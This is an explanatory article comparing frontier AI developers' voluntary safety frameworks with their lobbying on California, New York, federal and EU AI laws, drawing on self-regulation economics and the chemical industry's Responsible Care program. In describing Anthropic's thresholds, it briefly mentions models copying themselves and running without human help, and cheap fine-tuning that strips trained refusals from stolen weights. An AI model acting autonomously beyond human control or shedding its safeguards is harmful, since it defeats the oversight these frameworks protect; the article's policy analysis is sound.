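# AI companies' lobbying positions compared with their voluntary safety frameworks

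## Voluntary safety frameworks and the ways AI companies seek to influence law

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Laws usually identify them by the computing power or money they use for training, or by their revenue. Since September 2023, most of them have published a voluntary safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it.

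Over the same years, lawmakers tried to turn similar promises into legal duties. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. California's governor vetoed one safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and members of Congress introduced federal bills in 2026. The companies that had made the promises sometimes lobbied for these measures, sometimes against them, and often over their wording. People in the field disagree about whether voluntary promises lay the groundwork for legislation or serve as an argument against it. Comparing what a company asked of lawmakers with what it had already promised the public is one way to find out.

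### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from September 19, 2023, was the first of these frameworks. Anthropic modeled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and put Anthropic's model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe meant harm that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

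The threshold was the next level, ASL-3, which a model could reach in two ways. It could substantially increase the risk of someone causing mass harm, for example with a biological weapon, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer. Or it could show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. A model also qualified if it met either condition after extra tuning that cost less than 1% as much as its training. Anthropic included this provision because someone who stole the model could cheaply remove the refusals the company had trained into it.

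Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computation behind a model after allowing for better training methods. It designed the tests with a sixfold safety margin, so that if a model became dangerous at six units of effective compute, the tests would give a warning at one. A model just below one unit would pass, but it would be tested again at just under four units, before it reached six. This safeguard works only if the tests bring out everything a model can do, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on a model's abilities.

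Crossing the threshold triggered two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and even a state would have to spend heavily to do so. It would release the model only if leading experts failed to extract dangerous help after trying for many dozens of hours on each topic.

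Anthropic promised to pause training if a model triggered the warning before the required security was ready. If a model had already passed the threshold itself, the company would lock down access to the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy gave Anthropic three ways out of its commitment to pause. After pausing, the company could conclude that the test had been too cautious, write new tests and carry on. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company oversight body. Another clause allowed for the possibility of a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly. Anthropic had to publish any change before acting on it, which gave the promise some force, but the company could still change its own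 rule.

OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023. It covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI graded each as low, medium, high or critical. Biological risk was "high", for instance, if a model could enable someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course to create a threat. OpenAI would score each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop further only those that scored high or below. The chief executive or a delegate made these decisions. An internal safety group could advise on them but not block them, and the board could reverse them.

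Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* on May 17, 2024. It has "critical capability levels" where Anthropic had ASLs, and its language is softer throughout. The company was "aiming" to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and hoped to have the scheme running by early 2025. If a model set off the warning tests before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put development or release on hold, or add "additional protocols" such as more precise tests. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that the framework often uses the word "aim" and never "commit", and that it does not tie a given test result to a given safeguard. That seems a fair reading. Such loose wording also makes companies hard to compare, because it is hardest to show that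 a company has broken its promises when it promised the least.

All three companies have since rewritten these documents. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's framework had each reached version 3.1.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Companies had also begun to make joint promises. On July 21, 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers internal and external testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, labeling AI-generated images and sound, and publishing reports on what models can and cannot do. It also covers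 research on societal risks and the use of AI on problems such as climate change, but it contains no danger thresholds and no promise to stop.

The companies intended their voluntary commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The Biden administration announced the first round, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation. A signatory that later cited the commitments as a reason not to pass laws would therefore have contradicted the text it had agreed to.

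*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These figures probably understate what the companies did, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. But the White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders had little besides public evidence to judge them by.

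The second joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, went further. The British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, that 16 companies had signed it. The signatories included the large American developers as well as Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies would set the levels themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate".

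Some of those involved in the pledge expected law to follow. In the UK government's press release about it, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to accompany the pledge. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

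The Seoul summit did lead companies to publish safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve by March 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* committed the company to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level if it could not reduce the risk. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Paris deadline with its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated February 10. The draft applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, and the company promised an updated version within three months. The updated *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated August 20, about three months late, and describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

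The frameworks differ on whether the company commits to stopping development or release under certain conditions. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December), nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's cover release but not development, and that of the Canadian company Cohere covers neither. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, as having published no framework. They had missed the Paris deadline by about ten months, for which the Seoul text provides no penalty.

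### Who can enforce a voluntary promise

Within the companies, executives and boards are responsible for enforcing the frameworks. Anthropic named an officer to report to its board every quarter, and OpenAI planned outside audits, with its own safety group or leadership deciding how often. Governments mostly had to rely on what the companies reported. Before the Paris summit, for example, OpenAI (2025) published its own account of its progress on the earlier summit pledges.

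One legal route does not need a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can already act against companies that mislead consumers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the White House event, argued that this power covers broken pledges. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs. It judges a promise by the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, so careful drafting is only a partial defense. States have nearly identical powers. The commentary conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies some leeway, but predicted that the FTC would probably act.

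That prediction now looks optimistic, at least at the federal level. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the FTC reopened an earlier settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write customer reviews, and set the order aside, partly because it concluded that keeping the order would burden AI innovation. Rytr had not broken a safety pledge, so the case leaves the legal theory intact and is evidence only of the agency's willingness to enforce. The FTC still has some interest in AI developers. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, the agency proposed in 2026 to treat undisclosed ideological steering of a model's answers as a possible violation of the same statute. California's SB 53 provides a firmer basis for enforcement because it requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

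### How companies try to shape a bill

The most visible method is the position letter, in which a company tells a legislative committee where it stands on a bill. Besides supporting or opposing a bill, a company can take the position "support if amended", a conditional offer that is easy to misread. Anthropic (2024) used this label in a July 23, 2024 letter about SB 1047 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the California Assembly's appropriations committee. The company said it did not support the bill as written, listed the changes it wanted, and committed to support the bill only if legislators made all of them. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result. Whether such a letter helps or hurts a bill depends on how much the changes would remove. Position letters are about the best evidence available of a company's lobbying position, because they record the date, the position and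 often the exact provisions at issue.

Companies also submit written comments to agencies. An agency that proposes a rule or policy usually invites comments for a set period and generally publishes those it receives. The FTC, for example, took comments on its statement on steering until July 31, 2026. Some companies publish their own model rules as well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from a Washington think tank, counts Anthropic's proposed transparency framework among these because the company offered it to legislators to adopt.

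Trade associations lobby in their own name on behalf of member companies. Their letters are often public but rarely show which members asked for them or whether any objected. A developer can publish a safety framework while paying dues to a group that opposes a law requiring one. The dues are relevant to the developer's lobbying record, but they do not prove that it agreed with the group on that law.

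Much of the detailed lobbying happens in private, when company staff or hired lobbyists meet legislators and give them suggested wording. US federal law requires lobbyists to report their clients, their spending and the bills they worked on, and California has similar rules. The reports do not have to include the side a company took or the wording it proposed, which usually become public only through leaks, reporters or public-records requests. Comparing versions of a bill shows what changed, but not who wanted the change. SB 53, for example, gained a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote, according to CSIS. The origin of the Seoul commitments is also uncertain, though CSIS says they probably came out of negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

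Companies can also try to influence legislators through election spending. In federal races, a "super PAC", a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates, must disclose its donors, but some nonprofit groups that pay for political advertising do not have to. Even full disclosure covers only the money, so a donor's aims have to be inferred.

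A company that writes open letters is easier to accuse of inconsistency than one that works through trade associations and private meetings. A lack of documents is therefore weak evidence that a company did not try to influence a law.

### State law, federal law and preemption

Both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate AI companies in the United States. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also expressly bar states from legislating on a subject. Both are called preemption. Floor preemption sets a national minimum and leaves stronger state laws in force, while broader versions make the federal rule the only one. A moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, and Congress can impose one without writing any federal rule. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium in 2025 and dropped it. A president cannot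 preempt state law by executive order, so President Trump's order of December 2025 used other means. CSIS says the order includes a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and possible limits on federal money for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. As of mid-2026, most binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers were state laws. If Congress preempted them without replacing them, the companies would be left largely with their own voluntary frameworks.

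## Do voluntary commitments lead to regulation or head it off?

AI safety researchers began arguing over this question within weeks of Anthropic publishing the first framework. The AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, prompted the debate. Before the summit, the government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling". At the time, people called all such frameworks "responsible scaling policies", and critics feared governments would endorse them instead of passing binding rules or halting development.

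### The case that frameworks weaken the demand for law

The critics' argument could hold even if frameworks reduced risk somewhat. A framework could still do harm overall if it persuaded politicians that the companies had the problem under control.

Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, made this argument in most detail. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he compared the frameworks with practice in industries such as nuclear power, where an acceptable level of risk is set first and the operator then has to show that the actual risk is lower. US regulators, for example, require reactor designs in which core damage would occur no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy had no such figure. It described a model at its ASL-3 level as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world,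 and Campos objected that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

Campos argued that without numbers, policymakers would struggle to tell a demanding framework from a lax one. He expected companies to "push hard for the misleading version" by arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would hurt innovation. He also expected policymakers to accept it, because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. He wanted companies to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments", to state that governments should not adopt them as public policy, and to link to the rules the companies thought would be sufficient. A company that had followed this advice would have found it awkward to cite its framework later as a reason to oppose a bill.

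Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, wanted all progress toward human-level AI to stop. In an October 2023 essay, they wrote that companies were using their safety policies to "safety-wash scaling". They said they kept hearing in meetings that there was an acceptable way to continue, so there was no need to stop. They also accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of using its policy to make a moratorium look like the extreme option. Nobody can check their account of private conversations, but it is the closest thing to direct evidence from the 2023 debate that frameworks weakened demands for a halt.

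Much of the essay accused supporters of frameworks of lying about what they really wanted. One commenter replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. That seems right about honesty, but it doesn't settle the more important question here, which is whether winning a $15 minimum makes a $20 one harder to get.

In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares called for an indefinite pause and judged none of the companies' policies adequate. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI.) He still thought it was a good first step for companies to write down the conditions under which they would pause. But he objected that companies kept scaling up unless some vague condition for stopping was met, when he thought they should hold still unless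 they had a strong reason to go on. He also asked what governments would do if a leading company's tests showed that it should stop while smaller groups were close behind. A company's own framework can't settle that question because it doesn't bind anyone else.

Control AI, a campaign group founded that October, lobbied against any endorsement of scaling policies at the summit. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims success, noting that the summit's communiqué did not endorse these policies and that the prime minister declined to use the term. The group is the only source for its influence, and the victory lasted only six months, until Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where companies pledged to publish frameworks.

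### The case that frameworks prepare the way for law

The leading advocates of frameworks said publicly that law was necessary too. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes frameworks as something companies could do quickly by themselves, but it also reads, "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". METR edited the paragraph containing that statement on October 26, a month after publication, because readers worried that people would think it was recommending frameworks as a good substitute for regulation.

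METR argued that companies could try out tests and safeguards, find out which worked, and leave regulators with methods to borrow and experienced people to hire. It did not expect regulators to simply copy the results, because outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves.

Paul Christiano, a researcher whom METR credited with much of the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), "I don't think voluntary implementation of responsible scaling policies is a substitute for regulation." He argued that some companies would never adopt a framework, that those that did would lack adequate oversight, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He believed that frameworks would make effective law more likely, because they would give legislators information about existing practice and make serious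 precautions seem legitimate. He would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they would make regulation harder.

Christiano therefore accepted the critics' test but disagreed about the result. His evidence was fairly thin, since he relied on his impression from talking to people with more policy experience than he had. In the discussions he had seen, the most likely alternative to a voluntary framework was less action, whereas Leahy and Alfour were comparing frameworks with a halt. Much of the disagreement is about which comparison was realistic in late 2023.

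Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, came closest to conceding that voluntary commitments could head off regulation. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He granted that with responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in place, governments "may refrain from regulation, or simply enshrine RSPs into regulation" where they might have done something more ambitious. He considered regulation necessary and wrote that it "should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves".

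Karnofsky thought there was little risk that voluntary frameworks would head off regulation. He argued that if the public strongly supported tough rules, politicians would treat whatever the industry had accepted as a minimum. If the public did not, an industry norm of pausing under some conditions would be better than nothing. But he treats public support as fixed, and his argument does not rule out the critics' claim that frameworks would reduce it.

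Amodei said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that frameworks were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want governments to write Anthropic's policy into law word for word, because it was a first attempt and surely flawed. He hoped they would take the best parts of several companies' frameworks and build "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight". This is a useful standard for judging Anthropic's later lobbying, because it describes what the law should contain.

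Anthropic has continued to support regulation in general terms. In *The case for targeted regulation*, it urges companies to adopt safety frameworks voluntarily and adds that "enforceable regulation is also important". Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that governments had to go further than transparency rules, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. But a company risks little by making general statements, so its position on a particular bill, with particular penalties, is better evidence of whether it supports regulation.

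The two sides also disagreed about timing. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that people who wanted a pause should see enacting good frameworks as a necessary first step. A commenter on Campos's essay similarly argued that legislators would keep returning to AI as it grew in economic importance, and could strengthen the rules each time. Campos thought dangerous systems would arrive too soon for that. Legislators did return to the subject, for example in California in 2024 and 2025. But models improved quickly over the same period, so legislators could keep strengthening the rules, as the commenter expected, and still act too late, as Campos expected.

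### The economics of forestalling a law

Economists had a theory of this behavior long before AI companies had safety frameworks. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) takes the idea that an established company can discourage a competitor from entering its market and applies it to politics. In its model, the public is the potential entrant into politics. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so companies can discourage people from campaigning by voluntarily providing enough of what they want.

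Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 30. With no voluntary measures, the campaign yields a net gain of 70. If companies introduce measures worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so there is no longer a reason to campaign. If the measures were worth only 60, the law would add 40 and a campaign would still make sense. Companies benefit if measures worth 70 to the public cost them less than the law would.

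Companies can offer less when their critics are weak or disorganized, because a campaign for a law is then more costly or less likely to succeed. If the law is worth 100 to campaigners and the campaign would cost them 60, voluntary measures worth 40 are enough to stop it, since the law would add only another 60. Measures worth 40 are also enough if the campaign costs 30 but has an even chance of success, since the expected gain is then half of 60. In keeping with this, Maxwell and colleagues found that US companies cut their toxic emissions more where the threat of regulation was greater, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. This is good evidence that companies respond to the prospect of a law, but it does not establish that the cuts kept any law from passing.

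Heading off a law this way need not hurt anyone. In the first example, the public ends up with 70 either way, because it saves the cost of the campaign. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, argued in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that the public is unlikely to lose. If the voluntary measures prove inadequate, activists can use the resources they saved to press for more.

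That reassurance depends on people knowing what the measures are worth, which is difficult when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened. If the public believes a framework is worth 70 when it is worth 20, people don't campaign for the law and end up 50 worse off than if they had. This restates Campos's complaint about unquantified risk in economic terms.

The voluntary measures also have to last. If a company offers them while a bill is pending and weakens them afterward, the public has a reason to campaign again, but by then the bill's sponsors may have moved on and the coalition behind it may have broken up. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* describes a weakening of Anthropic's framework, the first and best known, so this is a real possibility. That doesn't mean Anthropic planned to weaken the framework when it made the pledge.

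### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is one of the best-studied examples of self-regulation under threat. In December 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, then found in a survey that Americans trusted its industry about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. It responded with a program called Responsible Care, which required every member to commit to codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the program to 1989. Lyon lists heading off excessive government intervention as one of the program's key goals, and quotes a former president of the association calling the program "the industry's franchise to operate".

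In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the Responsible Care program improved its members' environmental performance. They compared members with other chemical companies, about 1,500 companies in all, and found that members improved more slowly, after controlling for other differences between them.

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the whole industry was getting cleaner over time, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. This makes the result more troubling, because a member could point to real improvement and credit the program even while companies outside it did better. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions", because companies can enjoy a program's good name without doing the work.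 The industry replied in the same article that it had since modernized the program and added a mandatory security code with third-party verification. These changes are a fair defense of the later program, though they tend to support the researchers' point about the earlier one.

The comparison is complicated because companies chose whether to join. If companies that expected trouble with pollution joined to deflect criticism, members would look worse even if the program had no effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) accounted for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, by using factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have directly affected pollution at a given plant. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) group this study's result with King and Lenox's as evidence that such programs can be counterproductive,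 but note that other researchers find some voluntary pollution programs quite effective.

The evidence on accidents is more favorable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that participation improved safety. One possible explanation is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, whereas its neighbors bear most of the harm from its pollution. If so, voluntary AI safeguards should work best against harms that would fall mainly on the developer, and less well against a catastrophe, which would fall mainly on others.

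As in the early Responsible Care program, companies with AI frameworks largely judge their own compliance and face no set penalty for failure. But only a few companies are involved, and outsiders watch each one closely. These studies also measured whether Responsible Care worked, not whether it prevented legislation. The public would be worst off with a program that didn't work but still prevented legislation.

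### Why a company might want regulation

According to a rival theory, established companies often welcome regulation because it burdens their competitors more. People in the technology industry call this advantage a regulatory moat. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $20 million spends 25%. A company can also gain an advantage over rivals of its own size if it already does what the law would require.

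Lyon's example is DuPont, the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve production by 1999. After new scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop all production by 1999, and in June 1990 governments tightened the treaty to require a full phase-out by 2000. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, and DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes, so it gained more from the phase-out than any other company. Its promise had shown governments that a phase-out was affordable, which probably persuaded them more than lobbying could have.

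This closely resembles Amodei's argument that a framework can be a prototype for law, but adds a profit motive. A company that tests its models and stays competitive shows legislators that they can require the same of everyone. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the frameworks "support regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The commenter worried that companies would persuade governments to adopt the companies' own inadequate risk management, which would be a problem even if the resulting law put no burden on smaller competitors.

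Innes and Sam (2008) list both deterring regulation and raising rivals' costs among the reasons companies cut pollution voluntarily. Together, these two theories can explain almost any lobbying position, because opposing a bill can be read as protecting a voluntary scheme and supporting it as trying to burden competitors. The theories are useful only if they imply different positions on a bill's details. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs should want duties that reach its competitors and should resist exemptions for them. If a bill covers only the very largest developers, this theory cannot explain their support as an attempt to burden start-ups, though it may still explain why one large company supports the bill and another opposes it.

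Lyon suggests that the theories can also be separated by who makes the commitment. Companies in an industry acting together tend to be trying to head off a law, while a single company that moves first is more likely to be seeking an advantage from one. By that standard, Anthropic's 2023 policy looks more like DuPont's promise, and the joint pledges look more like Responsible Care.

But governments helped to organize the White House and Seoul pledges, and Lyon (2000) treats such programs separately in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, arguing that they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones. In 1993, the Clinton administration abandoned a proposed energy tax and later offered companies subsidies and voluntary programs. Lyon warns that companies have more reason to fight a proposal if they expect to be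 offered such benefits when it fails. On this view, the pledges resulted from governments' weakness as much as they caused it. That would fit a White House that could not count on Congress. But the White House had described its pledges as a step toward legislation, so a later failure to legislate would not show that they were a substitute for it from the start.

### Three uses of a voluntary commitment

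A company can bring its existing commitments into a debate about a law in three main ways.

| Use | What the company argues or asks for | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Companies already act voluntarily, so a binding rule is unnecessary | A letter, comment or testimony that gives voluntary measures as a reason to reject or weaken a rule |
| Deemed compliance | The law should treat a company as obeying it because the company has joined some other scheme, such as a code or an agency agreement | A clause to that effect, with a record of the company requesting or endorsing it |
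| Codification | The law should require what companies already do voluntarily | Support for a specific text that creates the duty, compared with the company's own framework at the time |

A company uses substitution only if it argues that its existing safety work makes a rule, or some part of it, unnecessary. Companies routinely describe their safety work at the start of a letter, but a company that then argues that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate AI has opposed the bill on other grounds. A company can use substitution against a single provision, such as a requirement for outside audits, while supporting the rest of the bill.

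The public loses little from a deemed-compliance clause if the other scheme is as strict as the law and the government can expel a company that breaks the scheme's terms. But if companies write the terms and can revise them at will, the clause is very generous to them and has much the same effect as substitution, even though a law exists.

The advocates of 2023 said they wanted voluntary commitments written into law, but such a law can also be weak. It might require each developer to follow whatever framework it writes for itself, which would make broken promises punishable but also give companies a reason to promise less. A company might even support a mild law to stop a stricter one, so any comparison of its lobbying with its framework has to include the alternatives under discussion at the time. A federal law that copies current practice adds protection where no law exists but may remove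 it where a state has gone further.

This evidence shows what companies argued and asked for, which may reveal little about their motives. Karnofsky's financial interest was a good reason to read him carefully, but it did not make his argument wrong. Executives may sincerely believe that a bill would make AI more dangerous and still use a substitution argument that leaves the public worse off. They may also support a good rule for selfish reasons, as DuPont probably did.

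Judging whether a company's argument had an effect requires separate evidence, mostly from the people it was meant to persuade, such as a governor who repeats it in a veto message or a sponsor who cites it to explain an amendment. The company's motive is more useful for predicting what it will do next. A company that supports a rule mainly because its rivals would have to pay may stop supporting it when its own costs rise.

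## Europe's AI Act: self-regulation proposals and the Code of Practice

Companies were lobbying over the European Union's AI Act before any of them had published a safety framework. The Act's first draft regulated AI mainly by its use. Systems used in areas such as education and employment counted as "high risk" and had to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because a customer can use the same model to write a poem or to screen job applicants. In 2022, EU legislators were deciding whether the high-risk requirements should apply to the developer of such a model, or only to the customer that put it to a high-risk use.

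### OpenAI's white paper of 2022

In a seven-page white paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued, as Microsoft and Google did, that general-purpose models should not count as high risk in themselves. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and published it in TIME in June 2023, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

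The draft Act at the time would have exempted a developer from the high-risk duties if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this condition could encourage companies to ignore misuse. It asked legislators to delete the condition and exempt any developer that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse its system, and took reasonable measures against those risks.

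The objection was sound because a duty that depends on what a company knows gives the company a reason to know less. But under the replacement, OpenAI could have avoided the high-risk duties largely by continuing its existing practices. It already screened its customers and restricted what they could build, an approach it called "industry-leading".

OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text that people could mistake for human writing. It said a separate article on labeling AI content was enough, and pointed to its own rules against misleading users. It wanted companies to be able to make safety updates without a new official assessment, as long as they reversed any update that proved harmful. It asked for exceptions for low-stakes tasks in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

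OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment on human-like text, along with earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It put a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, on developers of "foundation models", the powerful models that other companies build products on. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that this "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Since Microsoft and Google had sought similar changes, it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

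In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses. His testimony contrasts with the white paper partly because the paper was written eight months earlier and dealt with GPT-3, a much weaker model than those Altman wanted to license. OpenAI's spokesperson also said that the company had written the paper at policymakers' request and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. But while Altman was calling for strict regulation in general, he had many criticisms of the Act, the strictest law then proposed. That same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the warning.

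The white paper comes close to offering voluntary safeguards as a substitute for regulation. OpenAI described its safeguards at length, then complained that the draft Act might cover its models despite them. Leufer summed up the message as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair, because OpenAI's proposed wording would have made misuse assessments a legal condition of the exemption, and the company had also written that AI needed oversight from outside the industry. The paper is better read as proposing a substitute for the Act's high-risk duties than for the Act as a whole.

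### The proposal to govern foundation models through codes of conduct

By autumn 2023, negotiators had provisionally agreed on a tiered approach with stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. That November, France, Germany and Italy rejected this approach in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper" (the EU's term for an informal position paper). They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

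The only mandatory element was a model card, a document describing how a model works and what it can and cannot do. The governments suggested that cards could cover the number of parameters, the intended uses, studies of bias and the results of security testing, and said companies already published all of this. An AI governance body could check the cards, and companies could report one another for breaking the code. There would be no penalties at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the problem, the EU could create penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.

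The non-paper would have required less than the best voluntary framework of the time. Anthropic's policy, published two months earlier, included danger thresholds and a promise to pause, and the non-paper had neither. A developer could apparently have complied with an accurate model card showing that it had done very little testing.

Two European start-ups had lobbied hard for a lighter approach, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence. Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, had only 22 employees but had access to the highest levels of government. Its main lobbyist, the former French digital minister Cédric O, had said in 2022 that "we need more regulation", but he later helped organize an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with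 ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications and not models, a position the German government also adopted.

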